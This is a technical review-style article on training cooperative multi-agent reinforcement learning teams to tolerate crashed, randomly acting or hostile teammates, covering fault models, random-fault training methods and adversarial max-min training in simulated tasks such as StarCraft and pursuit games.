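# Training cooperative agents to withstand random teammate failures and malicious teammates

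## Cooperative teams and the ways a member can fail

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a job together. Each agent might control one robot in a warehouse, one car at a crossing or one soldier in a computer game. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control among the applications.

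Agents trained together learn to rely on one another. For example, a car may learn to enter a crossing because the other cars have always given way there. This reliance is much of why a trained team performs well, but it also makes the team vulnerable when a member freezes, acts at random or works against the rest.

Two lines of research try to prepare teams for failing members. Random-fault training is mainly meant to protect against broken machines. Members fail at random while the team trains, and the aim is a high average result over those failures. Adversarial training is mainly meant to protect against enemies, so the team trains against members that are learning to harm it. Only experiments can show whether protection against one kind of failure also holds against the other, which is called transfer.

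### How a team learns

In ordinary reinforcement learning a single agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward grows. In a cooperative team all members share one reward, and each member sees only its own part of the scene. The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sets it out, the agents act in parallel at every step, each on local information alone; each then gets a new observation, and the team gets a joint reward. The team's problem fits in one formula:

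$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\right],\qquad a_t^i\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_t^i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $s_t$ is the true state of the world at step $t$, and $a_t^i$ is the action of agent $i$. The agent draws this action from its policy $\pi_i$, given its own history of observations and actions, $h_t^i$. $R$ is the shared reward, and $H$ is the length of an episode, which is one run of the task. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A complete Dec-POMDP also specifies how actions change the state and what each agent observes of it. The team return is $J(\pi)$. Nominal performance is the team return, or in games the win rate, when every member works as intended.

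Yuan and colleagues give three reasons why such policies are hard to learn. Each agent's teammates change while it learns, so from its point of view the environment keeps changing. A shared reward does not show which member earned it, and the search space grows exponentially with the size of the team. Many methods therefore train centrally and execute separately. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the learning algorithm has access to the true state and every agent's history during training. After training, each policy can use only its own agent's history.

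QMIX, a widely used algorithm from 2018, illustrates how agents come to depend on their teammates. Each agent has a network that estimates a value for each of its available actions. A second network, the mixing network, combines the values of the agents' chosen actions with the state to estimate the whole team's return, and training adjusts all the networks to make that estimate accurate. During execution the mixing network is not used, and each agent takes the action that its own network values most. These values assume that its teammates do the same, so if a teammate fails, the agent acts on estimates that no longer fit its team. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that joint value networks trained in this way predict the team's reward poorly once some agents misbehave.

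### The test tasks

Researchers test these teams mostly in simulation, often on the same few tasks. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses all of the following tasks.

- StarCraft battles: a team of agents, one to each unit, fights an enemy army in the game StarCraft II. The standard collection of maps is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC); its second version, SMACv2, makes partial observability harder to cope with.
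- Level-Based Foraging: agents and food items each have a level, and the agents standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level.
- Traffic Junction: agents cross the intersections of a grid without colliding.
- Particle-world tasks: simple bodies move about under continuous control. In SimpleTag, several pursuers must coordinate to catch an evader.

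The effect of a failure depends on the task. In foraging, one idle agent can leave the team unable to collect a heavy item. In Traffic Junction, a stalled car also blocks the road.

### One bad member out of five

In 2020 Lin and colleagues measured how much a trained team depends on one member, in what they believed to be the first study of cooperative multi-agent learning under attack. Their team, trained with QMIX, played on a SMAC map where two Stalkers and three Zealots (two types of unit) face an identical enemy army. The team won almost every game. The researchers then took control of one Stalker and left the other four agents' policies unchanged.

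They tried several ways of choosing the victim's actions, playing 500 games with each. The simplest was to pick an available action at random. Another was to pick the action the victim's own network rated lowest. The most harmful was to train a new policy for the victim by reinforcement learning to minimize the team's reward, treating the other four agents as part of the environment.

| How the victim chose its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
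|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest-rated action | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Policy trained to minimise the reward | 9.39 | 0% |

(The abstract puts the undisturbed win rate at 98.9%, which does not match the results table.)

Lin and colleagues had in mind a less direct attack, for an attacker who cannot control the victim's actions but may still be able to falsify its observations. At each step, they searched for a small change to the victim's 96 input numbers that would make its unaltered policy choose the harmful action. The best version of this attack cut the reward by 10.62, nearly as much as the 10.65 cut when they used the same harmful policy to control the victim directly.

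The replays suggest that the team collapsed mostly because it was a unit short in a battle between equal armies. Under the lowest-rated actions, the victim walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden even after its team had lost. A hidden Stalker is effectively absent, so that row comes close to measuring four units against five. Absence alone lowered the team's reward by 9.48 points, and the policy trained to do harm lowered it by only 1.13 more. Random actions did about 84% of the damage that the trained policy did, and later work bases its severity index on this kind of ratio. Win rates were close to zero in every disturbed condition, so this map could show little additional harm from malice. The results also come from a single map and a single algorithm, and the team had no practice with a failing member.

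*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports over 82,620 experiments in four environments modelled on real applications, with 13 types of uncertainty. Under mild disturbance, tuning a team to cooperate better also made it more robust, but the link weakened as the disturbance grew. Robustness also did not generalise across types of disturbance, so claims of robustness need to specify the type. For example, a policy that withstood noise in all agents' actions could fail under noise in one agent's observations.

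### Kinds of failure

Engineers of distributed computing, where many machines work on one task over a network, have long classified failures. *Understanding Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Cristian, 1991) notes that components eventually fail, and describes a fault-tolerant system as one that either behaves in a well-defined way when a component fails or masks the failure from its users. A component's failure semantics are the errors that the system's designers expect from it. An error outside that set brings the service down because nothing handles it. A trained team probably has a similar weakness, since it learns to handle the failures it met in training.

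Carried over to agents, the classification runs roughly as follows.

- Crash: the agent stops and never acts again. Blanton (2026), in lecture notes on distributed systems, treats this "fail-stop" behaviour as the simplest type of crash failure.
- Freeze: the agent halts and later continues where it left off. Blanton's word is "pause".
- Random action: the agent goes on acting but picks among its available actions by chance. In the scheme of St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance*, a page of course notes, this is a response failure: the component does respond, but wrongly.
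- Wrong observation: the policy is sound but its input is false, through a broken sensor or through tampering, and the agent responds correctly to a scene that is not there.
- Byzantine behaviour: the agent may do anything at all, at any time, including the most harmful thing.

Any of these can be transient (it happens once), intermittent (it comes and goes) or permanent.

Even a simple crash can impair the teammates that still work. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of three pursuers with short-range radios, where the middle one passes messages between the other two. When it fails, it can no longer move, communicate or perceive, and the other two lose contact with each other.

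A "Byzantine" fault can be any kind of misbehavior, with or without malice, although many readers take the word to mean malicious. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". If the generals can send only oral messages, a solution exists only when more than two-thirds of them are loyal, so coping with one traitor takes at least four generals. The traitors stand for faulty components, and the guarantee holds whatever those components do. In one of the paper's examples, which involves no malice, a faulty input unit puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, and some processors read it as 0 while others read it as 1, so different parts of the system receive conflicting information, as they would from a traitor.

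Lamport and colleagues consider intent separately, where it matters, when they discuss signatures that let one processor check who sent a message. To guard against random malfunction, a processor can sign a message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by $P$, a power of two. A malfunctioning processor produces the right signature for a given message with probability $1/P$, which is about one in four billion for $P=2^{32}$. Against what they call a malicious intelligence, constructing the signature becomes a problem of cryptography. The simple scheme gives almost no protection in that case, because anyone who knows it can recover the secret multiplier from a single signed odd number by simple arithmetic.

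Fault-tolerant computers have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. This method does not carry over to a team of agents, because the members do different jobs from different places and usually have no common result to vote on. When one member is lost, the healthy members have to compensate by changing their behavior.

### The fault formula

Most experiments in this area produce failures by the same simple device. At each step, with probability $p$, the action of agent $i$ comes from a fault policy $\sigma_i$ instead of from its own policy:

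$$a_t^i\sim\begin{cases}\sigma_i(\cdot\mid h_t^i) & \text{with probability } p,\\[2pt] \pi_i(\cdot\mid h_t^i) & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases}$$

while the other agents keep to their trained policies. This is the fault process of Mguni and colleagues, who let at most one agent fail at a step in their simpler settings. In some runs it is always the same agent, and in others a fresh draw at every step decides which.

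The choice of $\sigma_i$ determines the kind of failure. If $\sigma_i$ always returns "do nothing", the agent freezes. If it gives every available action the same probability, the agent acts at random. If it is a policy trained to lower the team return, and $p=1$, the agent is a hostile teammate, or attacker, for the whole episode. If the agent receives a wrong observation, $\sigma_i$ is its own policy applied to a false input. This kind of fault is restricted, since the agent can take only actions that its policy would produce for some input. Because of this restriction, Lin and colleagues found certain harmful actions hard to provoke, and they changed the training of their harmful policy so that it preferred actions that were easier to provoke.

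With independent draws at each step, a fault lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, which for $p=0.05$ is barely more than one. An episode of 60 steps then contains three faulty steps on average, and about 95% of episodes contain at least one. To model a crash rather than these brief faults, the simulation must keep an agent failed once it has failed. If the agent fails with probability $p$ at each step, its mean working life is $1/p$ steps. Two experiments with "a 5% fault rate" can therefore differ greatly in how difficult they are for the team. Shi and colleagues make the probability itself variable, $p=F(s,t)$, so that the chance of a fault can depend on the state of the world and the time.

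### Timing and behaviour

When a teammate departs from its trained policy, someone may have chosen the timing to cause harm, or the actions, or both, or neither. These distinctions matter most for what follows.

| | Behaviour random | Behaviour chosen for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Timing random | Random fault: a loose contact scrambles a robot's commands now and then | An intruder with an unreliable connection steers the robot into the worst action whenever the link happens to work |
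| Timing chosen for harm | A jammer can scramble the commands but not steer, and waits until the robot enters the crossing | Full sabotage: the attacker chooses both the moment and the action |

A random fault, in the strict sense, is a departure whose timing and behaviour do not depend on how much harm they do. It is in the top left corner, and full sabotage is in the bottom right. The trained policy of Lin and colleagues belongs with sabotage. It controlled the victim at every step, and in the replays it used that control to keep the victim hidden until the team was almost beaten, then moved the victim towards the enemy, where it was defeated.

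Existing work includes the mixed corners. Mguni and colleagues train a component, the Switcher, that chooses when a malfunction occurs and which agent it affects. The malfunctioning agent then follows either a random policy or a worst-case one. For comparison, they also replace the Switcher with a random trigger. This section groups the choice of agent with the choice of moment because both determine where the fault lands rather than what the agent does afterward.

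An attacker who can take over an agent without limit or penalty will do so at every step, so timing matters only when takeovers are restricted. Experiments on timing therefore either penalize the attacker for each takeover or set an attack budget, a limit on how many times the attacker may take over an agent's action.

### Hard cases

A random fault can do as much harm as sabotage. Suppose an actuator jams and the agent repeats one action for the rest of the episode, and that action happens to be the worst available, such as stopping a car in the middle of a junction. If the actuator is equally likely to jam in any of five positions, one jam in five will be in the most harmful position. Chance is very unlikely, however, to produce a harmful plan that keeps changing. An agent that picks uniformly from five actions at every step has a probability of $5^{-10}$, about one in ten million, of matching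 a particular sequence of ten. An attacker's main advantage over an accident is that it can adapt from step to step, which matters little in a task where the worst conduct is to stand still. Physical causes make faults even harder to distinguish from attacks, because they can make a fault coincide with the moment of greatest harm without any intent. For example, a motor overheats under load, and the load may well be heavy when the team needs the motor most. A state-dependent fault probability like that of Shi and colleagues can represent this, whereas a constant $p$ cannot.

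A shared software bug can make many agents fail at once. It still counts as a random fault under the definitions, since its timing and content are unrelated to harm, but the usual fault process assumes that failures happen one at a time or independently. If five agents each fail independently with probability 0.01 at a given step, all five fail together with probability $10^{-10}$, but if a single bug with probability 0.01 makes them all fail, that probability is 0.01. Guarantees against Byzantine agents don't help, because they cover arbitrary behaviour from only a limited number of members, and the bug affects more than that. Parameter sharing, the common practice of running all agents on one set of network weights, makes cooperative learning more exposed to such failures. The *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists parameter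 sharing among the standard practices that can hurt robustness, though its experiments concern uncertainty in general and do not single out shared bugs. The two-by-two table does not include how many members fail together.

A saboteur can also look merely broken. A Stalker that wanders off and hides could have a navigation fault, and the attacker trained by Lin and colleagues looked like this for the first part of the game. According to a set of distributed-systems slides, also titled *Fault tolerance*, it is in general impossible to tell deliberate failures from unintentional ones.

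*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) proves a related result about harm. The setting has two agents with two actions each, one state, and one step per episode, and the result holds even if the team knows that agent 2 is Byzantine. The proof constructs two such environments in which the attacker behaves identically and the public record has the same probability distribution. In both, the team has zero ordinary regret, which is the gap between its return against this teammate and the best return possible against that teammate. The paper also defines security regret, which concerns the harm the attacker could have done, whether or not it did it. Over $K$ episodes, the expected security regrets in the two environments add up to $K$, so in at least one of them the expected security regret is at least $K/2$. The team cannot find out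 which environment it is in by watching longer, so a member's past behavior is not enough to determine its goal or how much damage it could do.

The amount of harm a failure does is separate from whether anyone intended it, as two experiments by Lin and colleagues show with the same team and the same victim. In one, an attacker tried to make the victim take the actions chosen by the trained harmful policy, but could alter the victim's observations only in the smallest steps tried, which probably often failed to produce the intended action. The team still won 83% of its games. In the other, the victim acted at random, with no attacker, and the team won 3.4%. A robustness test that reports only the intent or only the harm therefore doesn't establish the other.

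## Training with randomly failing teammates

In the average return that random-fault training maximises, each fault counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim D}\big[J(\pi,f)\big]=\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{f}D(f)\,J(\pi,f)$$

Here a fault $f$ specifies which agents fail, if any, when they fail, and what they do instead of following their policies. $J(\pi,f)$ is the team return when $f$ occurs. The designer chooses the fault distribution $D$.

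Which policy scores best depends on $D$, as an invented example shows. Suppose one policy earns 20 when every teammate works and 8 when one fails, while a more cautious policy earns 19 and 15. If a share $q$ of episodes contains a fault, the averages are $20-12q$ and $19-4q$, so the cautious policy is better only when $q$ is above one eighth. With faults in 1% of episodes, the first policy scores higher on the objective, even though it does much worse when a teammate fails.

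### The training loop

Several of the methods below build on MADDPG, a 2017 algorithm that gives each agent two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy. The critic, used during training only, estimates the return from the observations and actions of all agents. Training with random faults repeats four steps.

1. Draw the fault. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, do this once, before the episode starts: each agent crashes with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and stays crashed to the end. de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, draw again after every step, and a drone that fails never returns.
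2. Override the action. The failed agent does nothing or acts at random, and the healthy agents choose their own actions as usual.
3. Record the transition. A transition is the record of one step: what the agents observed, what they did, the reward, and what they observed next. It goes into a replay buffer, a large store of past steps, together with a flag $m_i$ that is 1 while agent $i$ works and 0 once it has failed.
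4. Update the healthy members. The algorithm draws a batch of transitions from the buffer and adjusts the networks, leaving out the failed agent. That agent's actions no longer come from its policy, so their results carry no information about how to improve it.

Shi and colleagues leave the failed agent out by multiplying each agent's error by its flag. In the notation used here, their critics minimise

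$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i m_i\,\big(Q_i(o,a)-y_i\big)^2\Big],\qquad y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(o',a')$$

where $Q_i(o,a)$ is the critic's estimate for agent $i$, given everyone's observations and actions. The target $y_i$ is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

When a drone fails permanently in the method of de Souza Lamenza and colleagues, its learning target ends with its last reward, while the survivors' targets continue with a smaller team. The failed drone therefore gets no credit for any later success it prepared. The researchers saw no evidence that this mattered in their task.

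### Early methods

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied false information in a task where three agents must cover three landmarks but only one agent observes the landmarks' true positions. They gave the critics an attention layer, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so that training could put most of the weight on the agent with correct observations. In the hardest version, the well-informed agent changed during the episode. Ordinary MADDPG scored −63.44 there, the attention method −42.48, and a reference method with ideal sharing of observations −41.25. According to the paper's equations, only the critic uses attention and each policy depends on its own agent's observation, so it is unclear how misinformed agents find the landmarks after training.

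Zhao and colleagues moved on to crashed agents, in what they believed to be the first study of unexpected crashes in multi-agent systems. Their "coach" is a rule that sets the crash rate for each episode. It can keep the rate fixed or raise it steadily from zero. The version they recommend adapts the rate to the team's performance $e_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\rho\,\big(\mathbf{1}[e_t\ge\beta]-\alpha_t\big)$$

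If performance reaches the threshold $\beta$, the crash rate moves a small fraction $\rho$ of the way towards 1. Otherwise, it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. The coach also discards draws in which far more agents crash than expected at the current rate, because the team could learn little from them.

They tested the coach on four StarCraft maps, with crashed agents acting at random. The table gives the percentage of games won at crash rates of 0.01 and 0.10, averaged over five training runs.

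| Map | QMIX without crashes in training | Fixed rate of 0.10 | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0, 56.9 | 86.9, 74.8 | 88.6, 79.2 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.3, 43.6 | 83.6, 48.1 | 88.0, 51.7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1, 71.6 | 90.0, 78.0 | 94.2, 81.1 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6, 68.6 | 88.9, 70.0 | 93.9, 71.3 |

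Most of the gain on the first map has little to do with crashes. With three agents and a crash rate of 0.01, only about 3% of episodes contain a crash, so handling crashes better could add at most about 3 points to the win rate. The adaptive team's win rate was 21.6 points higher than the ordinary team's, so it must have also played better when no agent had crashed. The ordinary team's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. The Marine map gives cleaner evidence that the adaptive team handles crashes better, because both teams won about 94% of games at the low crash rate and the adaptive team was almost ten points ahead at the high rate.

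It is less clear that the improvement came from adapting the rate. On the first and third maps, the finished adaptive team won 79.2% and 81.1% of games at a crash rate of 0.10. Both figures are above every threshold that Zhao and colleagues tried, so the rule was probably still raising the rate beyond 0.10 when training ended. None of the fixed-rate teams trained above 0.10, so a higher fixed rate might have done as well.

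### Attention and prioritised sampling

In December 2024, Shi and colleagues studied failures that occur mid-episode. They first measured the effect of these failures in a chase task, where three agents have 35 steps to catch a prey. A team trained without faults completed 87.2% of its episodes, but only 38.2% when agent 2 failed at step 5. In one replay, the two working agents still approached the prey, then hovered in a corner while it escaped.

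Their method, AACFT, starts by marking the failure in the networks' inputs. The critic receives zeros in place of the failed agent's action, and in place of its observations a number far larger than any normal reading. The failure is then easy to recognise, but inputs of that size disrupt the critic's training. An attention layer can shut them out:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((W_q e_i)^{\top}(W_k e_j)\big)}{\sum_{r}\exp\big((W_q e_i)^{\top}(W_k e_r)\big)},\qquad b_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,W_v e_j$$

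Here $e_j$ is the critic's encoding of agent $j$'s observation and action, and $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. The critic computes agent $i$'s value from $b_i$. The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. If training drives the weight on a failed agent towards zero, that agent's abnormal input has little effect on the estimate.

The actor also has an attention layer, but it cannot simply ignore a broken teammate, which may be blocking the way or need rescuing. For each task, the designer decides whether a failed agent still matters. If it does, the input keeps its last known state; otherwise, the input shows the large number. Each agent also receives a status for every teammate, which can be "normal", "out of communication range" or "fault". AACFT therefore learns how to use a fault report and does not have to infer faults from odd behaviour.

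The second part of the method changes which transitions the algorithm replays. It ranks the stored transitions by how large an error the network currently makes on them, gives the transition at rank $k$ the priority $p=1/k$, and samples with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\kappa}}{\sum_k p_k^{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa=0$ the algorithm samples every transition with equal probability, and a larger $\kappa$ makes it sample difficult transitions more often. The critics share one ranking of transitions, and each actor has its own. Once the team has learned the ordinary task, the largest errors should come from transitions that follow a fault. Correction weights reduce the influence of frequently sampled transitions, and by the end of training they completely cancel the bias from uneven sampling.

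The tests covered four scenarios with three agents each, differing in what the fault requires of the survivors:

- Abandonment: they continue the chase and ignore the failed agent.
- Recovery: agent 3 carries something valuable, so if it fails, agent 2 must go back and touch it before the chase continues.
- Navigation: they redistribute two landmarks among themselves.
- Patrol: an enemy disables one agent, and the other two must give up patrolling and pursue it.

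In the first three scenarios, Shi and colleagues compared AACFT with three alternatives, training each method four times. Ordinary MADDPG, which used the same networks before and after a fault, came close to AACFT only in navigation. A version with separate critics for normal operation and for each teammate's failure did better than AACFT when agent 2 failed in the recovery scenario, but did poorly elsewhere. M3DDPG, which prepares agents for worst-case changes in their teammates' behaviour, had lower completion rates than AACFT in all three scenarios. AACFT's advantage was largest when agent 3 failed in the recovery scenario, where the survivors have to reassign tasks. In the patrol scenario, AACFT hardly learned anything until the researchers added prioritised sampling.

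The timing of the fault made only a moderate difference. The trained team completed 78.9% of episodes when the fault came at step 5, 77.0% at step 10, 79.8% at step 15, 80.8% at step 20 and 84.6% at step 25, against 84.1% with no fault, over 2,000 episodes for each setting. In all four scenarios the failed agent is completely disabled, and only the work it leaves to the others varies, although Shi and colleagues say that their method handles "various types of faults". Their open-source platform can also restrict an agent's actions or add noise to its observations.

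### What has followed

The same group soon moved away from purely random faults. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, simulated four vehicles merging onto a highway, some of which misjudge the position and speed of a neighbour. The misled vehicle and the neighbour it misjudges are picked at random, but a trained network generates the error. The vehicles get no fault report, so each uses a second network, with a memory of recent observations, to flag suspicious readings and estimate the true values. In 1,000 test episodes, this second network detected 95.8% of the faulty readings and cut the average position error from 9.10 metres to 3.36.

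By contrast, De Souza Lamenza and colleagues found that they could leave failures out of training if they varied the team size. Their drones fly over a field to collect data from 1 to 36 ground sensors. Each training episode used a random team size of one to eight drones, with small teams more likely. The researchers trained three policies this way, giving each drone a 0, 0.0005 or 0.002 probability of failing at each step, and tested each policy at all three rates. In every combination, the drones collected all the data in 98.9% to 99.7% of missions. The policy trained without failures was the fastest, at about 31 seconds per mission. A fourth policy, trained without failures and always with five drones, did much worse as the failure rate rose. The policy trained on varying team sizes kept a high success rate even when all but one drone failed after the first step.

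This can work because a failed drone disappears from the task, which leaves the survivors in the same position as a smaller team that has already visited some of the sensors. Training had covered teams of every size, so the drones did not need practice with mid-flight failures. Starting with a smaller team also amounts to a crash before the first step, much like the crashes in Zhao and colleagues' work, so this is still random-fault training in a broad sense.

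The finding probably does not extend to tasks where a failed agent stays in the way, as a stalled car does in Traffic Junction. The mission was also easy to finish in time, since the limit was 500 seconds and a single drone needed about 119 seconds on average. All drones knew immediately when a teammate had gone. Each policy came from a single training run, so some differences in speed between policies may be chance.

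### What the team learns

Teams trained with faults learn to cover for a missing member. Zhao and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where two agents must touch two buttons within 20 steps and each agent sees only its own position. After ordinary training, each agent touches the nearer button and then wanders, even if its partner has crashed and the other button is untouched. After training with crashes, each agent goes on to the second button whether or not its partner has crashed, because it cannot tell. The extra trip does no harm here, because the game ends as soon as both buttons have been touched.

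AACFT's agents have information about the failure and can respond to it specifically. In one recorded episode of the recovery scenario, agent 3 failed at step 10. Agent 2 turned back and reached it by step 24, agent 1 also turned back to stay in radio contact, and the two caught the prey at step 50. Agent 2's actor put all its attention weight on the failed agent's location, then moved it to the prey after the recovery. When agent 2 failed instead, the critics of the other two agents moved their weight off it. Removing the attention layer from either the actor or the critic made results worse in most cases, which is better evidence that the layer is useful than the weights alone.

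Agents also learn to discount misleading behaviour. On one StarCraft map, Marines have to take turns firing and drawing the enemy. When one Marine began to act at random, a neighbour in an ordinarily trained team stopped acting sensibly too, but the neighbour kept acting sensibly in the team trained with crashes. Zhao and colleagues suggest this neighbour had become familiar with abnormal observations.

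A third response is to learn a better tactic than a full team needs, which leaves a margin for losing a unit. Eight healthy Stalkers can beat three Stalkers and five Zealots just by attacking, and ordinarily trained teams learn only that tactic. The team that trained with crashes learned to split up. Some members drew off the slower Zealots by attacking and stepping back, while the rest concentrated their fire on the enemy Stalkers. The win rates on this map show only a small benefit, however. At a crash rate of 0.10, the adaptive team was 2.7 points ahead of ordinary QMIX, with standard deviations of 12.2 and 4.9 points.

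Adding agents can also give a team spare capacity, even if it never trains with failures. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) reports a test in which agents dropped out with probability 0.9, but only after training had ended. A group of twelve kept an average reward of about 33, and a group of three about 19. If the dropouts are independent, at least one agent is working 72% of the time in a group of twelve but only 27% of the time in a group of three, so group size may explain much of the gap.

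Training with other kinds of faults may also make agents depend less on their teammates. In *UC-PSRO* (2026), simulated swarms trained with more and more of their messages missing. In tests, their success rate rose as more messages were lost. The paper tentatively suggests that training pushed each agent towards a more decisive policy of its own, which relied less on close coordination. However, losing messages is a milder fault than losing an agent.

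### Informative faults are rare

Agents trained with random faults learn about failures only from those sampled during training. Shi and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance in the replay buffer. Episodes look alike until the fault, then diverge depending on which agent failed and when. With three agents and 35 time steps, there are 105 combinations of agent and time step, so each appears in about 1% of faulty episodes, while every episode adds experience of normal play.

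The team also learns nothing from many faults, because they do no harm. Suppose a car's brief fault matters only during the 2 steps out of 40 when the car is in the junction, and one episode in ten contains such a fault at a random step. Then one episode in 200 contains a fault the team can learn from. In their highway study, Shi and colleagues argue that random errors injected into observations are mostly too small or too ill-chosen to affect driving. They trained vehicles on random errors, froze the policies, and then trained a network to find worse errors, which reduced the reward far below its level under random ones.

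Training with rare crashes can make a team perform worse. On the Marine map, a team trained at a fixed crash rate of 0.01 won 86.9% of games at that rate, while the team trained without crashes won 94.1%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that on an easy map, occasional crashes mainly add noise to learning.

One remedy is to inject faults more often than they occur in reality, but this changes the objective. In the invented example above, a designer who raises the share of faulty episodes from 1% to 20% gets the cautious policy, which does worse on average at the true rate. Prioritised sampling avoids this because its correction weights restore the original average. In the patrol scenario, it eventually drew transitions from after the fault almost 30% more often than uniform sampling would, and among earlier transitions it favoured those just before the fault. But it can only reuse faults already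 in the buffer. The Switcher of Mguni and colleagues instead seeks out harmful faults during training, and it worked better than a random trigger in their comparison.

### The assumed faults may be the wrong ones

The experimenters chose the fault rates in these studies rather than taking them from the failure records of real machines. A team trained at the wrong rate can do worse than one trained without crashes. At a crash rate of 0.10 on the Marine map, the team trained at 0.10 won 78.0% of games, the team trained without crashes won 71.6%, and the team trained at 0.01 won 65.6%.

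Training on the wrong kind of fault is harder to correct than training at the wrong failure rate. The version of MADDPG with separate critics needs a critic for each kind of failure its designer anticipated. AACFT assumes that the surviving agents learn of a failure immediately, and the drone training assumes that a broken teammate disappears. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues list intermittent communication and partial loss of function as cases still to study.

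A standard inequality limits how much such errors can change the average. If $D$ is the assumed distribution and $D'$ the real one, then for any policy

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{f\sim D}[J(\pi,f)]-\mathbb{E}_{f\sim D'}[J(\pi,f)]\Big|\;\le\;(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D')$$

$J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any set of faults. Suppose that 2% of real episodes contain a fault that training never included, and that $D$ is otherwise accurate. The average return then differs from the expected return by at most 2% of the possible range. The inequality doesn't limit the loss within those episodes, where the team may get the lowest possible return. If an enemy chooses the faults, the unfamiliar fault can occur in every episode, and the bound allows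 a loss as large as the whole range.

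## Training with hostile teammates

Adversarial training replaces the average over faults with the worst case. Suppose one member $i$ is hostile and follows an attack policy $\sigma_i$ for the whole episode, while the others keep to the team policy $\pi$. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i,\,\sigma_i}\;J(\pi,i,\sigma_i)$$

where $J(\pi,i,\sigma_i)$ is the team return under that attack. A policy that solves this problem is a max-min policy. Take the two invented policies from the previous section, and suppose that 8 and 15 are also their returns against the most harmful attacker. The objective then favours the cautious policy however rare attacks are. It also ignores nominal performance. A third policy that earns 16 with or without an attacker would win, although it earns 3 less than the cautious one whenever nobody attacks.

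*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) states a milder objective, which includes nominal performance and averages over who is hostile:

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\phi,\sigma)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a set of hostile members and $\sigma$ is their joint attack policy. The average can be high even if the team does badly when one particular member turns hostile. For example, if a team of five earns 18 when any one of the first four members turns hostile but only 3 when the fifth does, the average is 15 and the worst case is 3.

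### The training loop

The loop alternates between training an attacker and training the team.

1. Choose which member is hostile, usually at random. Some methods choose several.
2. Play some episodes in which the hostile member follows its attack policy and the others follow their team policies.
3. Update the attack policy by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the team reward, while the other members' policies stay fixed.
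4. Update the other members' policies on the team reward, while the attack policy stays fixed.
5. Return to step 1. After the last round, discard the attack policies and deploy the team.

Lin and colleagues carried out only step 3, so their team never adapted to the attacker. With the teammates' policies fixed, this step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so a most harmful attacker exists for every fixed team.

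### Order and speed of updates

Suppose a robot must pass through a left or a right corridor, and a hostile teammate, the attacker, can park in one of them. The return is 1 if the robot gets through and 0 otherwise. If the robot always goes left, the attacker learns to block the left corridor and the return is 0. If the attacker's policy then stays fixed while the robot learns, the robot switches to the right corridor and the return is 1. The max-min policy is to choose each corridor with equal probability, which gives an average return of 1/2 whatever the attacker does.

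Whichever side updates last therefore looks strong. A team that has just finished training against a fixed attacker may score 1 and still be helpless against a new one, so a fair test requires training a new attacker against the finished team. The training loop may also never settle. In the corridor example, if the robot and the attacker each learn a full response to the other, they keep switching sides and never reach the even split. Smaller updates reduce the swings but don't guarantee that they stop.

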